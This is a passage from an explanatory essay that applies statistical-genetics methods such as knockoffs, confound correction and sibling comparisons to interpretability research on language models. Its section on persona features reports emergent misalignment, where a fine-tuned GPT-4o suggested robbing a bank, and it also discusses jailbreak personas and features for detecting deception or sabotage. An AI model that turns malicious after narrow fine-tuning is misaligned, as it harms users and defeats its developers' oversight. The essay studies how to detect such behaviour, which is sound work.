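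Enkhbayar applied the method to SAE features, using Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations among all 32,768 features would have required far more sentences, so he kept the 512 with the highest average activity. At a target rate of 10%, the cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features passed.

These numbers show how many features must have been on the negative side. The condition requires

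$$\frac{1 + N}{129} \le 0.1$$

so *N* can be at most 11. A twelfth feature with a *W* of −0.158 or lower would have raised the ratio to 13/129, just over 10%. The method therefore allows for up to about 12 false findings among the 129. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the guarantee concerns the average over many repetitions, and a single list can be worse.

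The guarantee also depends on the copies being interchangeable with the original features. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same averages and correlations as the features, but feature activity doesn't follow a bell curve. One selected feature was zero on 95% of the inputs, whereas a Gaussian copy would almost never be exactly zero. The regression might systematically favor either the original or the copy, and then the sign of *W* would no longer be a coin flip.

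Candès and colleagues also used a Gaussian stand-in, for variants that can only be 0, 1 or 2, but they tested it in their simulations. Enkhbayar reports no such test, though it would take little compute. It would keep the real activations, use invented labels that depend on 50 known features, and count how many of the selected features are among the 50. His published figures give some reassurance, because 203 of the 383 features that failed (53%) had a positive *W*, close to the 50% expected by chance.

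Enkhbayar used one random seed, so nobody knows how many of the 129 selected features would appear in a second run. He also points to a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.4, which is their average *W* divided by the average absolute value of *W* among the rest. Part of this ratio comes from the selection itself. If all 512 values were random draws from a bell curve centered on zero, picking the top quarter would still give a ratio of about 2.

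Keeping only the most active features doesn't create false findings, because the selection doesn't use the labels. But it left more than 98% of the dictionary untested, and it favors features active almost everywhere. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that several studies have found features active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens. Seven of Enkhbayar's top ten were active on over half of the inputs. This selection would probably remove features for sabotage before testing, since they are likely to be rare in ordinary text.

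Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The second part doesn't follow, because the regression may need only one of two features that carry the same information. The method can also miss real effects when the copies are too similar to the originals. Enkhbayar used a simple recipe that gives every feature the same degree of independence from its copy. In the Crohn's data, that recipe would have produced an average correlation of 0.92 between a variant and its copy. Candès and colleagues used a more elaborate recipe that reduced the correlation to 0.43.

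A negative *W* only means that the copy happened to get the larger weight. Null features get a negative *W* half the time by chance, and the method relies on this to estimate the number of false findings. He also describes the features with the most negative *W*, down to −0.445, as actively misleading, but a negative *W* doesn't show that.

The study shows that researchers can run knockoffs on SAE features, and Enkhbayar was right that interpretability needs something like them. The figure of 129 is provisional until someone tests the knockoff copies and repeats the run.

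### OpenAI's two-stage search for persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAI's dictionary of 2.1 million features without calculating p-values. They shortened the list with a simple ranking, then tested the remaining features by steering.

The behavior was emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered earlier in 2025. When developers train a model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, the model can give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

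In the first stage, the researchers ran the original GPT-4o and the misaligned models on 44 test prompts. They averaged each feature's activity over all the tokens and calculated how much higher it was in each misaligned model than in the original. They then averaged this increase over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by the result and kept the top 1,000, or about one in 2,000.

In the second stage, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, and another model graded the answers for malicious or illegal content. They then adjusted the steering strength for each of the most promising features so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. From these, they selected the ten features that made the original model most misaligned. Subtracting these features from misaligned models made those models behave better.

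They worked out what the ten features stood for only after this. The strongest was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concerned sarcasm, and one concerned understatement. A researcher who began by searching the feature names for malice could easily have passed over "understatement".

Wang and colleagues' ranking of features by how much their activity rose would alone have been a poor guide to which ones most influenced the behavior. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth, and none of the nine features above it made the final list. The other nine features on that list ranked between 31st and 573rd.

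The two stages also ease the problem of multiple tests. Steering 1,000 features requires a threshold of 0.05 / 1,000, or 5×10⁻⁵, about 2,000 times as lenient as the threshold for the full dictionary. Wang and colleagues gave no error rate for their ten features, but chance is unlikely to explain the strongest one. Its rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the kinds of advice and code the researchers tested. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

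In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since run a similar search on four open models. They again found features for sarcasm and for the personas people use in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Steering a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

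As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this was a fairly easy case. They already knew the behavior, a model could grade it reliably, and the extra training was so short and narrow that the misaligned persona was likely to be among the largest changes. A behavior that appears in one transcript out of 10,000 would be much harder to find by comparing averages.

### When more data gives false confidence

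All these methods require an accurate count of independent observations, which is easy to get wrong with text. Many of the ten persona features reflect properties shared by long stretches of a document, so their activity on one token is correlated with their activity on the next.

Suppose researchers collect 200 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, label every transcript as honest or deceptive, and treat the 200,000 tokens as separate observations. All the tokens in a transcript have the same label. If a feature's activity on any two tokens from the same transcript has a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the estimated effect is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

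$$1 + (1{,}000 - 1) \times 0.05 \approx 51$$

The 200,000 tokens then carry as much information as about 3,900 independent ones, and the true standard error is about seven times the reported one. A feature with no link to deception would pass the threshold of 1.5×10⁻⁶ about half the time. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, that means about 16,000 false findings even after the Bonferroni correction.

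The remedy is to use one number per transcript, as Anthropic did when it took each feature's maximum. Transcripts from the same prompt still aren't independent, just as relatives in a genetic study aren't. Geneticists often remove close relatives from the sample, as Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024) did in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*. They trained neural networks to predict schizophrenia from 290,522 variants and scored how much each variant contributed to the prediction. To learn what scores arise by chance, they also trained ten networks on shuffled diagnoses. Interpretability researchers can likewise shuffle behavior labels, as long as they shuffle by whole prompt, keeping each prompt's transcripts together, instead of by single token.

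Very large samples cause a problem even if every observation is independent, because very weak correlations can pass the significance threshold. For a correlation *r* in *n* observations, the estimate is about *r*√*n* standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 accounts for only 0.01% of the variation in a behavior, but with about 230,000 transcripts it would pass the threshold of 1.5×10⁻⁶. Yelmen and colleagues note that growing collections of genetic data let GWAS detect even the smallest signals.

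In a language model, almost every feature depends on some property of the text, and almost every property of the text correlates at least slightly with any behavior. With enough transcripts, most features in the dictionary could pass the significance threshold. A significant result would then show little more than that the correlation isn't exactly zero. Researchers can require a minimum effect size, but they still need to know how large an effect would appear in a model that had learned nothing.

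### Random networks as the null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring this directly by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis, with no correction for multiple tests, found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

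In a similar demonstration, the paper runs a BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and tests for correlations between the model's activations and the sentiment of each review. Many correlations have p-values below 0.05. According to the paper, these would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, which it omits on purpose. But a probe trained on the random model's activations also predicts sentiment better than chance, and correcting for the number of tests does not remove that result.

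A probe can find information about sentiment in a network with random weights because the network still turns each word into an arbitrary but consistent pattern. The probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Its success reflects the text and what the probe learned, since the network itself is untrained.

To separate the two, the paper compares the trained model with many random ones. The p-value is

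$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

The researchers used 1,000 sentences to train sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT and of 100 random versions. Probes on all the trained layers did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

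The trained model did better in a test of geography, which used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The random versions kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network) and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the model does learn something about geography beyond its embeddings, but comparing it with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

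The choice of null model decides what a positive result means:

| Null model | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations carry some information about the label |
| All weights random | Training added information to what the words provide |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | The layers added information to what the embeddings provide |

The first row may be enough for a monitor that only has to detect bad transcripts, but a claim that the model has learned a concept of deception needs one of the other two rows.

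Applying this test to a whole dictionary raises two problems. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and reaching 1.5×10⁻⁶ would take more than 650,000 networks. A random network also has no feature that corresponds to a particular feature in the trained one. Researchers can solve both problems by comparing each feature in the trained model with the *best* feature from each random network. If the trained model were no different from the random ones, the chance that any of its features would beat the best from all 100 would be about 1%, however large the dictionary. Training 100 extra SAEs would take a lot of compute, but a search over neurons needs no SAEs.

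A random network can't produce deceptive transcripts, so researchers have to run it on ones the trained model wrote. Its output is gibberish even without steering, so steering tests still need to compare against random features from the trained model instead.

The labels researchers give to features need the same scrutiny. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, they scored automatic descriptions by how well each description predicted which words activated its feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. In a control where each word got a new random pattern every time it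 appeared, the descriptions worked only about as well as chance.

In the random networks, most features were active on only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score for descriptions is not evidence of learned concepts, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. It agrees with the earlier finding on BERT that people see convincing patterns in the top examples for random directions. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, including Pythia-70M, so the result casts less doubt on Enkhbayar's study than on work with larger models.

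### How much of this carries over

The corrections for multiple testing carry over almost unchanged, because they need only valid p-values and a complete count of the tests. Knockoffs are promising, but Enkhbayar's study doesn't yet establish that the knockoff copies work for features that are usually zero. The definition of chance used in genetics needs the most revision. Shuffling the diagnoses in a GWAS reasonably approximates a genome with no link to the disease, but shuffling behavior labels sets too low a bar for a language model, because the text already contains information about the behavior. A feature meant to show what a model has learned should therefore also outperform the best features of random networks given the same transcripts.

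## Confounding by ancestry and by type of prompt

A feature can pass a strict threshold, outperform the best features of random networks, and still have no influence on the behavior. This happens when something else, such as the type of prompt, affects both the feature and the behavior. Geneticists have the same problem with ancestry. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the correlation is real and a larger study only measures it more precisely.

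### The chopsticks gene

Hamer and Sirota (2000), in *Beware the chopsticks gene*, retell a well-known invented story. A geneticist asks several hundred students how often they use chopsticks, tests their DNA, and finds a marker that accounts for nearly half of the variation. The geneticist gets the same result at another university and announces the discovery of a gene for chopstick use. Two years later, the gene is found to be an immune-system gene. Its versions have different frequencies in Asian and white students, who differ in chopstick use for cultural reasons.

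The repeat study failed to expose the error because the second university had a similar mix of students. Nobody would be misled by this example, but Hamer and Sirota point out that a study of schizophrenia in a sample of Irish and Italian Americans could go wrong in the same way and still look publishable.

Something like this did happen in research on diabetes among the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of the disease. One version of an immune gene seemed to protect against it. That version was more common in Europeans, so people who carried it tended to have more European ancestry, which was associated with a lower risk of diabetes. Almost any variant more common in Europeans would have looked protective.

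Geneticists call such differences in ancestry within a sample population structure. A small example shows how it creates an association. Suppose a sample has two groups of equal size. At some position in the genome, the letter C makes up 80% of the copies in group A and 20% in group B. A disease affects 60% of group A and 20% of group B, for reasons unrelated to this position. With 1,000 copies from each group, the counts are:

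| | From people with the disease | From people without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, letter C | 480 | 320 | 60% |
| Group A, other letter | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Group B, letter C | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Group B, other letter | 160 | 640 | 20% |
| Both groups, letter C | 520 | 480 | 52% |
| Both groups, other letter | 280 | 720 | 28% |

The letter makes no difference within either group, but in the combined sample it goes with much higher odds of the disease:

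$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{520 / 480}{280 / 720} \approx 2.8$$

For comparison, an odds ratio of 1 means no association. With two groups of equal size and no effect within them, the false covariance between letter and disease is

$$\frac{1}{4} \times (0.8 - 0.2) \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.06$$

Because the two differences are multiplied, the false association disappears if either is zero. A sample can therefore contain many ancestries without confounding a particular trait, as long as the trait is equally common in all of them. If the two differences have opposite signs, the false association is negative and can hide a real positive effect.

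The same numbers can illustrate confounding in a language model. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 transcripts of role-playing games, with rules written as bulleted lists, and 1,000 transcripts of ordinary customer questions in plain prose. A feature for bulleted lists is active in 80% of the games and 20% of the customer transcripts. The model deceives someone in 60% of the games and 20% of the customer transcripts, and the formatting has no effect on whether it does. In the combined sample, the model is deceptive in 52% of the transcripts where the feature is active and 28% of the others. The p-value is about 7×10⁻²⁸. About 400 transcripts would typically be enough for the feature to reach the threshold of 1.5×10⁻⁶ for a dictionary of 32,768 features. Comparing the model with random networks might not help, since a trained model may well represent formatting better than a random one.

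### Corrections that use the genome itself

If geneticists knew which group each person belonged to, they could add it to the regression as a covariate, and the effect in the example would fall to zero. But ancestry is a matter of degree, and people know their own only roughly, so geneticists use the DNA to estimate either ancestry itself or how much it distorts the results.

In 1999, Pritchard and Rosenberg proposed testing 15 to 20 random markers alongside the candidate gene. If the random markers also correlated with the disease, the sample probably mixed people of different ancestries, and the finding was suspect. Hamer and Sirota pointed out that this would not work for a search of the whole genome, where nobody can say which markers are controls and which are candidates.

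*Genomic control* gets around this by using all the variants as controls. The test of each variant gives a statistic called χ², the square of the estimate's distance from zero in standard errors. If no variant had an effect and the sample had no structure, the median χ² would be about 0.455. Geneticists therefore calculate

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{median } \chi^2}{0.455}$$

and divide every variant's χ² by λ. In a study of average blood sugar in 14,618 women, λ was 1.039, according to *Novel Association of HK1 with Glycated Hemoglobin in a Non-Diabetic Population*. A χ² of 30 would fall to 28.9.

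This correction assumes that structure inflates the test statistics of all variants equally. It therefore corrects too little for a variant whose frequency differs greatly between groups, like the one in the example, and corrects unnecessarily for a variant with the same frequency everywhere. Genomic control also assumes that most variants have no effect. If thousands of variants each have a small effect on the trait, they raise the median too, and the correction removes real signal.

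*Principal components* are the most common remedy. A computer finds the direction along which people's variants differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. In a European sample, one of the main directions typically runs from north to south. Each person gets a score for each direction, and the regression includes the first ten or so scores as covariates. This works if the confounding follows those directions. In the blood-sugar study, adding ten components lowered λ only from 1.039 to 1.033, so they accounted for little of the small inflation. Components calculated from common variants can also miss differences that arose recently, such as those between neighboring regions.

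*Mixed models* use the relatedness between every pair of people instead of a few directions:

$$\text{trait} = \text{effect} \times \text{copies} + g + \text{noise}, \qquad g \sim N(0, \sigma^2 K)$$

Here *g* is one number per person representing the rest of their genetic background, and *K* is a table of how closely each pair of people is related. Close relatives are expected to have similar values of *g*, so the model doesn't attribute to the tested variant similarities that relatedness already explains. This correction assumes that confounding follows relatedness. Differences in diet or schooling do so only to the extent that people who share an environment are also genetically similar.

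*LD score regression* tries to measure how much confounding is left. It relies on linkage disequilibrium (LD), the tendency of neighboring variants to be inherited together. A variant's LD score, ℓ, is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. A variant with a high score stands in for many neighbors, so it is more likely to pick up a real effect from one of them. For variant *j*, the expected statistic is

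$$E[\chi^2_j] = \frac{N h^2}{M}\,\ell_j + N a + 1$$

where *N* is the number of people, *M* the number of variants, *h²* the share of the trait's variation that the variants explain, and *a* the contribution of confounding. Real effects make χ² rise with the LD score, and confounding is supposed to raise it by the same amount for every variant. Geneticists plot χ² against ℓ, fit a line and look at where it crosses zero on the ℓ axis. This intercept should be 1 if there is no confounding. If the average χ² in a study is 1.5 and the intercept is 1.05, confounding accounts for about a tenth of the excess.

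In the equation, the part due to confounding grows in proportion to the number of people. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension*, a review, likewise warns that larger samples amplify the effects of even modest population structure. It also notes that confounding tends to be smaller when a study includes many ethnic groups instead of two or three, because the biases differ in direction and partly cancel.

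### How European height misled geneticists

From 2012 onward, studies found that variants associated with greater height were more common in northern Europe than in southern Europe, and that the difference was too large to be due to chance. They concluded that natural selection had favored taller people in the north. Berg and colleagues later described the case as seemingly "ironclad" because several teams had confirmed it with different methods. Most of these studies took their effect sizes from GIANT, a consortium that had combined data from 79 studies totaling 253,288 people, each of which had corrected for principal components.

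Two teams repeated the analysis with effect sizes from the UK Biobank, which has DNA and health data on nearly 500,000 British residents. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found that the trend from south to north disappeared. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), some of whom had worked on the earlier studies, looked for recent selection within Britain in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*. They measured the correlation between the evidence that a variant affects height and signs that its height-increasing version had recently become more common. The correlation was 0.078 with GIANT's data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵) and statistically indistinguishable from zero with the UK Biobank's.

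The two sets of effect sizes agreed closely, with a squared correlation of 0.78 across 1,652 variants. But where they differed, GIANT's estimates tended to be more positive for versions more common in Britain than in Tuscany. This pattern explained only about 6% of the variation in the differences.

So small a bias matters because the selection studies added up many variants. They calculated a polygenic score for each population, a sum over about 1,700 variants of the version's frequency times its effect. Suppose each estimate is wrong by *c* times *d*, where *d* is the difference in frequency between north and south. The error in the difference between the two populations' scores is then

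$$\sum_j 2 \times (c\,d_j) \times d_j = 2c \sum_j d_j^2$$

Squares are never negative, so the errors all add up in the same direction. If *d* is typically 0.1 and each estimate is off by 0.001 standard deviations of height, the total error over 1,700 variants is 0.34 standard deviations, or about 2 cm. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.008 standard deviations. Testing any single variant would not reveal the problem, because the standard error for one variant in a study of 250,000 people is around 0.003.

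Berg and colleagues reran the British analysis without correcting for ancestry, using only people of British descent, and again found no trend. They concluded that the UK Biobank gave better results mainly because its participants had similar ancestry, and that differences in correction methods mattered less. When they used a mixed model on a sample that also included other Europeans, some of the suspicious patterns returned in a weak form.

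Confounding can rise with the LD score and so look like a real effect in LD score regression. The method had seemed to support the selection story because the signal rose with the LD score, but Berg and colleagues found that British and Tuscan frequencies also differ more for variants with high LD scores. When natural selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the variants inherited with it. Where LD is strong, this affects more variants and leaves fewer ancestors contributing to the next generation, so frequencies drift apart faster between populations.

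A study of about 17,500 pairs of siblings had also supported the claim of selection, and such studies are supposed to be unaffected by population structure. Berg's team noticed that 1,201 of the study's 1,642 top variants linked the older version of the variant to greater height, where one would expect about half. In November 2018, the sibling study's team reported that a software bug had left the confounding in their results. After the correction, 851 of 1,699 variants linked the older version to greater height, and the signs of selection disappeared.

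The claim still has some support. A much larger sibling study in 2022 again found evidence that selection favored taller people, and Sohail and colleagues saw signs of it among the variants most strongly linked to height. But the strong version of the claim, which rested on adding up thousands of weakly associated variants, lost its support.

### Siblings and the inheritance lottery

A parent who has one C and one T at some position passes on either one with equal probability. Two children of the same parents can therefore differ there by chance, although they have the same ancestry and mostly the same home. *Building causal knowledge in behavior genetics* (Madole and Harden, 2022) compares effects estimated within families to the average effects in a randomized medical trial. It calls both "shallow" causes, because neither kind of estimate shows how the effect comes about, and the effect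 may differ from person to person.

In a sibling GWAS, each person's count of copies is split into the family average and the deviation from it:

$$\text{trait} = \text{constant} + b_1 \times (\text{copies} - \text{family average}) + b_2 \times \text{family average} + \text{covariates}$$

If one sibling has two copies and the other has one, the family average is 1.5 and the deviations from it are +0.5 and −0.5. Ancestry affects only the family average, so the estimate of interest is *b*₁.

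In *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) compared within-sibship estimates with those from an ordinary GWAS of the same people, covering 25 traits in about 178,000 siblings. For variants already known to have strong links with each trait, the within-sibship estimates were 47% smaller for years of education, 50% smaller for symptoms of depression, 22% smaller for cognitive ability and 10% smaller for height. For 17 traits, including body-mass index and blood pressure, they found little evidence of a difference.

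Ancestry is only one reason for the shrinkage. Parents' genes also affect their children through the home, for example if parents with more education read to their children more. And people tend to choose partners who resemble them. When tall people have children with tall people, height variants on different chromosomes end up together in the same children, so an ordinary GWAS estimate for each variant includes part of the others' effects.

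Unlike sibling studies, studies of parents and children don't need two children to compare. They add the parents' DNA to the regression, so that the versions a parent did not pass on serve as the control. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* estimates the direct effect as the coefficient for the transmitted versions minus the coefficient for the untransmitted ones. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in 17 cohorts and filled in missing parents' DNA using their relatives' DNA.

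They then estimated how much of the genome-wide variation in ordinary GWAS effects was unrelated to direct effects. The share was about 11% for height, 48% for education and 59% for depressive symptoms, even though the ordinary estimates had been corrected for principal components. Tan and colleagues think uncorrected population structure is the main cause. Most variants have almost no direct effect, so even a little confounding makes up a large share of their estimates. Confounding matters much less for the variants with the strongest associations, so they don't conclude that well-replicated GWAS findings are false.

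Family studies disagree about cognitive ability. Howe and colleagues found that common variants explain 24% of its variation in an ordinary analysis but only 14% within families. Tan and colleagues got about 19% both ways, and for ten traits they found that ordinary estimates were too small. They suggest that Howe's team may have included too many variants that were inferred inaccurately instead of measured. Siblings can also influence each other, and random inheritance doesn't remove that influence. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, simulated such influences within families and found that sibling comparisons generally failed to recover the direct effect of a polygenic score.

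The main drawback of these designs is lower precision. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, analyzed Norwegian children together with both parents. An ordinary GWAS of these children found 98 variants for height and 26 for school test results. After the team added the parents' DNA to the analysis, only 5 variants for height and 1 for test results still passed the threshold of 5×10⁻⁸. Most of the lost variants may well be real, because for variants already known from earlier research, the effects shrank by only 11% for height and 23% for education, while the standard errors grew by 38%. With those changes, a height variant would need an original p-value of around 3×10⁻¹⁷ to stay significant.

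### What a probe learns from its prompts

A probe is more exposed to confounding than a single feature, because its training finds whatever combination of activations best predicts the labels. In the example with two sources of transcripts, a probe could learn to recognize the games instead of deception. It would be right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing "honest". If every deceptive transcript came from a game and every honest one from a customer, it would be right every time.

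*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this as underspecification. When two explanations fit the training data equally well, the data can't determine which one the probe has learned, and the two can make different predictions on new prompts.

The simplest check is to test the probe separately within each source. If it only distinguishes games from customer transcripts, it will do no better than chance within either one. Results that vary by type of question are also a warning sign. The hallucination probe that worked well only on biomedical questions may have learned something particular to biomedical text.

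In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on such a task only by memorizing each word's label. If it scores nearly as high on the control task as on the real one, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network, because the probe is powerful enough to learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores *selectivity*.

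A control task does not detect confounding by type of prompt. A probe that recognizes bulleted lists rather than deception could still have high selectivity if it is too simple to memorize random labels. A better control is to train the same kind of probe to predict the source of each transcript and check how closely its output tracks that of the deception probe.

### A test case in models of the cell

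The most thorough test of confounding in a neural network so far comes from biology. Single-cell foundation models are transformers, like language models, but they learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, with genes in place of words. They have many attention heads, which determine how much each gene's representation draws on every other gene's. Researchers have read strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

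*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this reading on two models, scGPT and Geneformer. The main data came from an experiment in which biologists turned down genes one at a time in a line of human cells and recorded which other genes changed. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that change should be those with strong attention to the gene that was turned down.

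Attention in Geneformer predicted the changes with a score of 0.704, where the score is the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, and 0.5 is guessing. The plain correlation between two genes' activity scored almost the same, at 0.703. A single gene's average activity, how much its activity varies, and how often the measurement misses it were all better predictors, with scores between 0.81 and 0.88.

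None of the three properties depends on which gene the biologists turned down. A gene whose activity varies a lot is more likely to change, whatever happens to the cell. These properties are confounders, like ancestry in a GWAS, because they correlate with both strong attention and a large response.

A weak predictor can still add something to a strong one, so Kendiukhov tested attention together with the three properties. The properties alone scored 0.895 across 559,720 pairs of genes, and adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. The sample was large enough that an improvement of 0.005 would almost certainly have been detected. He also matched each gene that changed with five similar genes that had not. Attention alone then scored 0.609 and again added nothing to the three properties.

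In another type of cell, from the retina, attention scored higher than correlation (0.748 to 0.658) over more than 1,000 experiments because it was a better stand-in for the properties of single genes. The three properties scored 0.942 there, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. Without these controls, the comparison would have looked like evidence that the model had learned about regulation.

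Kendiukhov then removed attention heads from Geneformer. He ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, and measured how removing some of them changed the score of 0.704:

| Heads removed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5 that match the database best | 0.704 |
| 20 that match it best | 0.703 |
| 50 that match it best | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |
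| 5 that match it worst | 0.706 |

The heads that best matched known biology therefore mattered less to the score than random ones. Removing the five worst-matching heads slightly improved the score, so the best-matching heads were not the most dispensable. Removing the best-matching heads changed the model's output much more than removing random heads did, so the lack of an effect on the score doesn't mean the intervention failed.

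This part of the study is less convincing than the rest. All the changes are small, and the score depends so heavily on the properties of single genes that a head could carry information about regulation without changing the score much. Kendiukhov acknowledges that he had no positive control, meaning a known regulatory signal to show that the tests could detect one. For 7 of the 18 regulatory genes he examined individually, attention matched known links clearly better than chance.

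The choice of adjustment also made a large difference. Removing what average activity, variability and missed measurements could explain eliminated about 76% of attention's above-chance match with the database. Adjusting a later layer for how similarly two genes vary instead left 97% of the match intact. Whether attention in these models contains biology beyond simple statistics therefore depends on which statistics count as simple. Neither result shows that attention is useful for predicting what happens when a gene is turned down.

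Studies of language models need the same kind of baseline. Before concluding that a feature predicts deception, researchers can fit a model that uses only the prompt's length, topic, format and common words. They can then check whether adding the feature improves the model's predictions on prompts from a source that was not used to find the feature or fit the model.

### Matched prompts without a lottery

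Confounding is in one respect easier to deal with in language models than in people, because researchers usually know where each prompt came from and can change the prompt, whereas geneticists have to infer ancestry. If researchers run every prompt once with bulleted lists and once in plain prose, the formatting feature is equally common in both sources, so one of the two differences in the covariance formula is zero and the false association disappears. The British height data suggest that balancing the prompts this way works better than correcting for confounding afterwards. When researchers can't balance the prompts, drawing them from many sources makes it more likely that the biases will partly cancel.

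Researchers can also adjust for the type of prompt, as geneticists adjust for ancestry, but doing so discards some of the variation in the feature. In the example with frequencies of 80% and 20%, it discards 36%. If the feature were active in 99% of the games and 1% of the customer transcripts, only 4% of the variation would remain, and researchers would need about 25 times as many transcripts for the same precision.

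Adjustment can also remove a real effect. Suppose role-playing games lead to deception because they activate a feature that makes the model lie. Adjusting for prompt type then removes most of the evidence for that feature, which is the difference between games and customer questions. Berg and colleagues considered the same possibility for height, and ran their analysis without the correction partly to rule it out. Interpretability researchers should also report results with and without adjustment. They should avoid adjusting for anything the model produces while it writes, such as answer length, since the behavior may have caused it.

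The corrections that rely on the structure of the genome are a poor fit for language models. Genomic control assumes that most variants have no link with the trait, but nearly every feature in a language model correlates with some property of the text. LD score regression assumes that confounding is unrelated to how strongly a variant correlates with other variants. But features often correlate with each other because they respond to the same topics and formats, so the features with the most correlations are probably also the most confounded.

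Two transcripts from the same prompt are the nearest counterpart to a pair of siblings. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it may deceive someone in one attempt and not in the next. Comparing such attempts removes every difference between prompts, including those nobody measured. Many pairs are useless because the model behaves the same way in both, a problem that also makes sibling studies expensive. But extra attempts take little compute. If a prompt leads to deception 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one case.

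However, sampling randomizes the model's words rather than its features directly, while inheritance randomizes the variants themselves, independently for different chromosomes and before the trait develops. The model's activations are the same in every attempt until it has picked its first random word, so there is nothing to compare before then. After that, a single different word can change thousands of features at once, along with everything the model writes next. A feature may then be more active in the deceptive attempts because the model has already written a lie and is now processing it.

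Pairs of prompts written to differ in one concept, like those Anthropic used to choose features for Claude Mythos Preview, avoid some of this confounding because researchers can compare activations before the model answers. But people choose the wording, and if the deceptive prompts tend to be longer or contain the word "secretly", those differences are confounded with deception across the pairs. Matching therefore carries over from genetics as a way to remove known differences between prompts, but a difference between two matched transcripts is weaker evidence of a cause than a genetic difference between two siblings. To reproduce the random inheritance that makes sibling comparisons useful, researchers would have to steer the feature up or down at random while keeping the prompt the same.

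## Correlated neighbors: which feature does the work

Comparing siblings removes confounding by ancestry, but it can't separate the effects of two variants that lie side by side on a chromosome. A child almost always inherits both from the same copy of a parent's chromosome, so if one affects the trait, the other will be associated with the trait too. Language models also have groups of similar features, such as several that respond to the color green, and a search that finds one will often find the rest.

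### Why the strongest hit may have no effect

Before a parent passes on a chromosome, the parent's two copies of it swap long stretches. They do this at only a few places, so two variants 10,000 letters apart are separated about once in 10,000 generations. A new mutation is therefore inherited with the same nearby variants for a very long time. This causes linkage disequilibrium (LD), which geneticists measure as the correlation *r* between two variants' columns of 0s, 1s and 2s.

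Suppose variant A affects a trait, its neighbor B does not, and the two have a correlation of 0.95. A variant's z-score is its estimated effect divided by the standard error. If A's expected z-score is 6, B's is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. Both are beyond 5.45, which corresponds to the threshold of 5×10⁻⁸. Random error moves the two scores mostly together, but not entirely, and the chance that B ends up ahead is

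$$\Phi\left(-6\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.95}{2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.95) \approx 17\%$$

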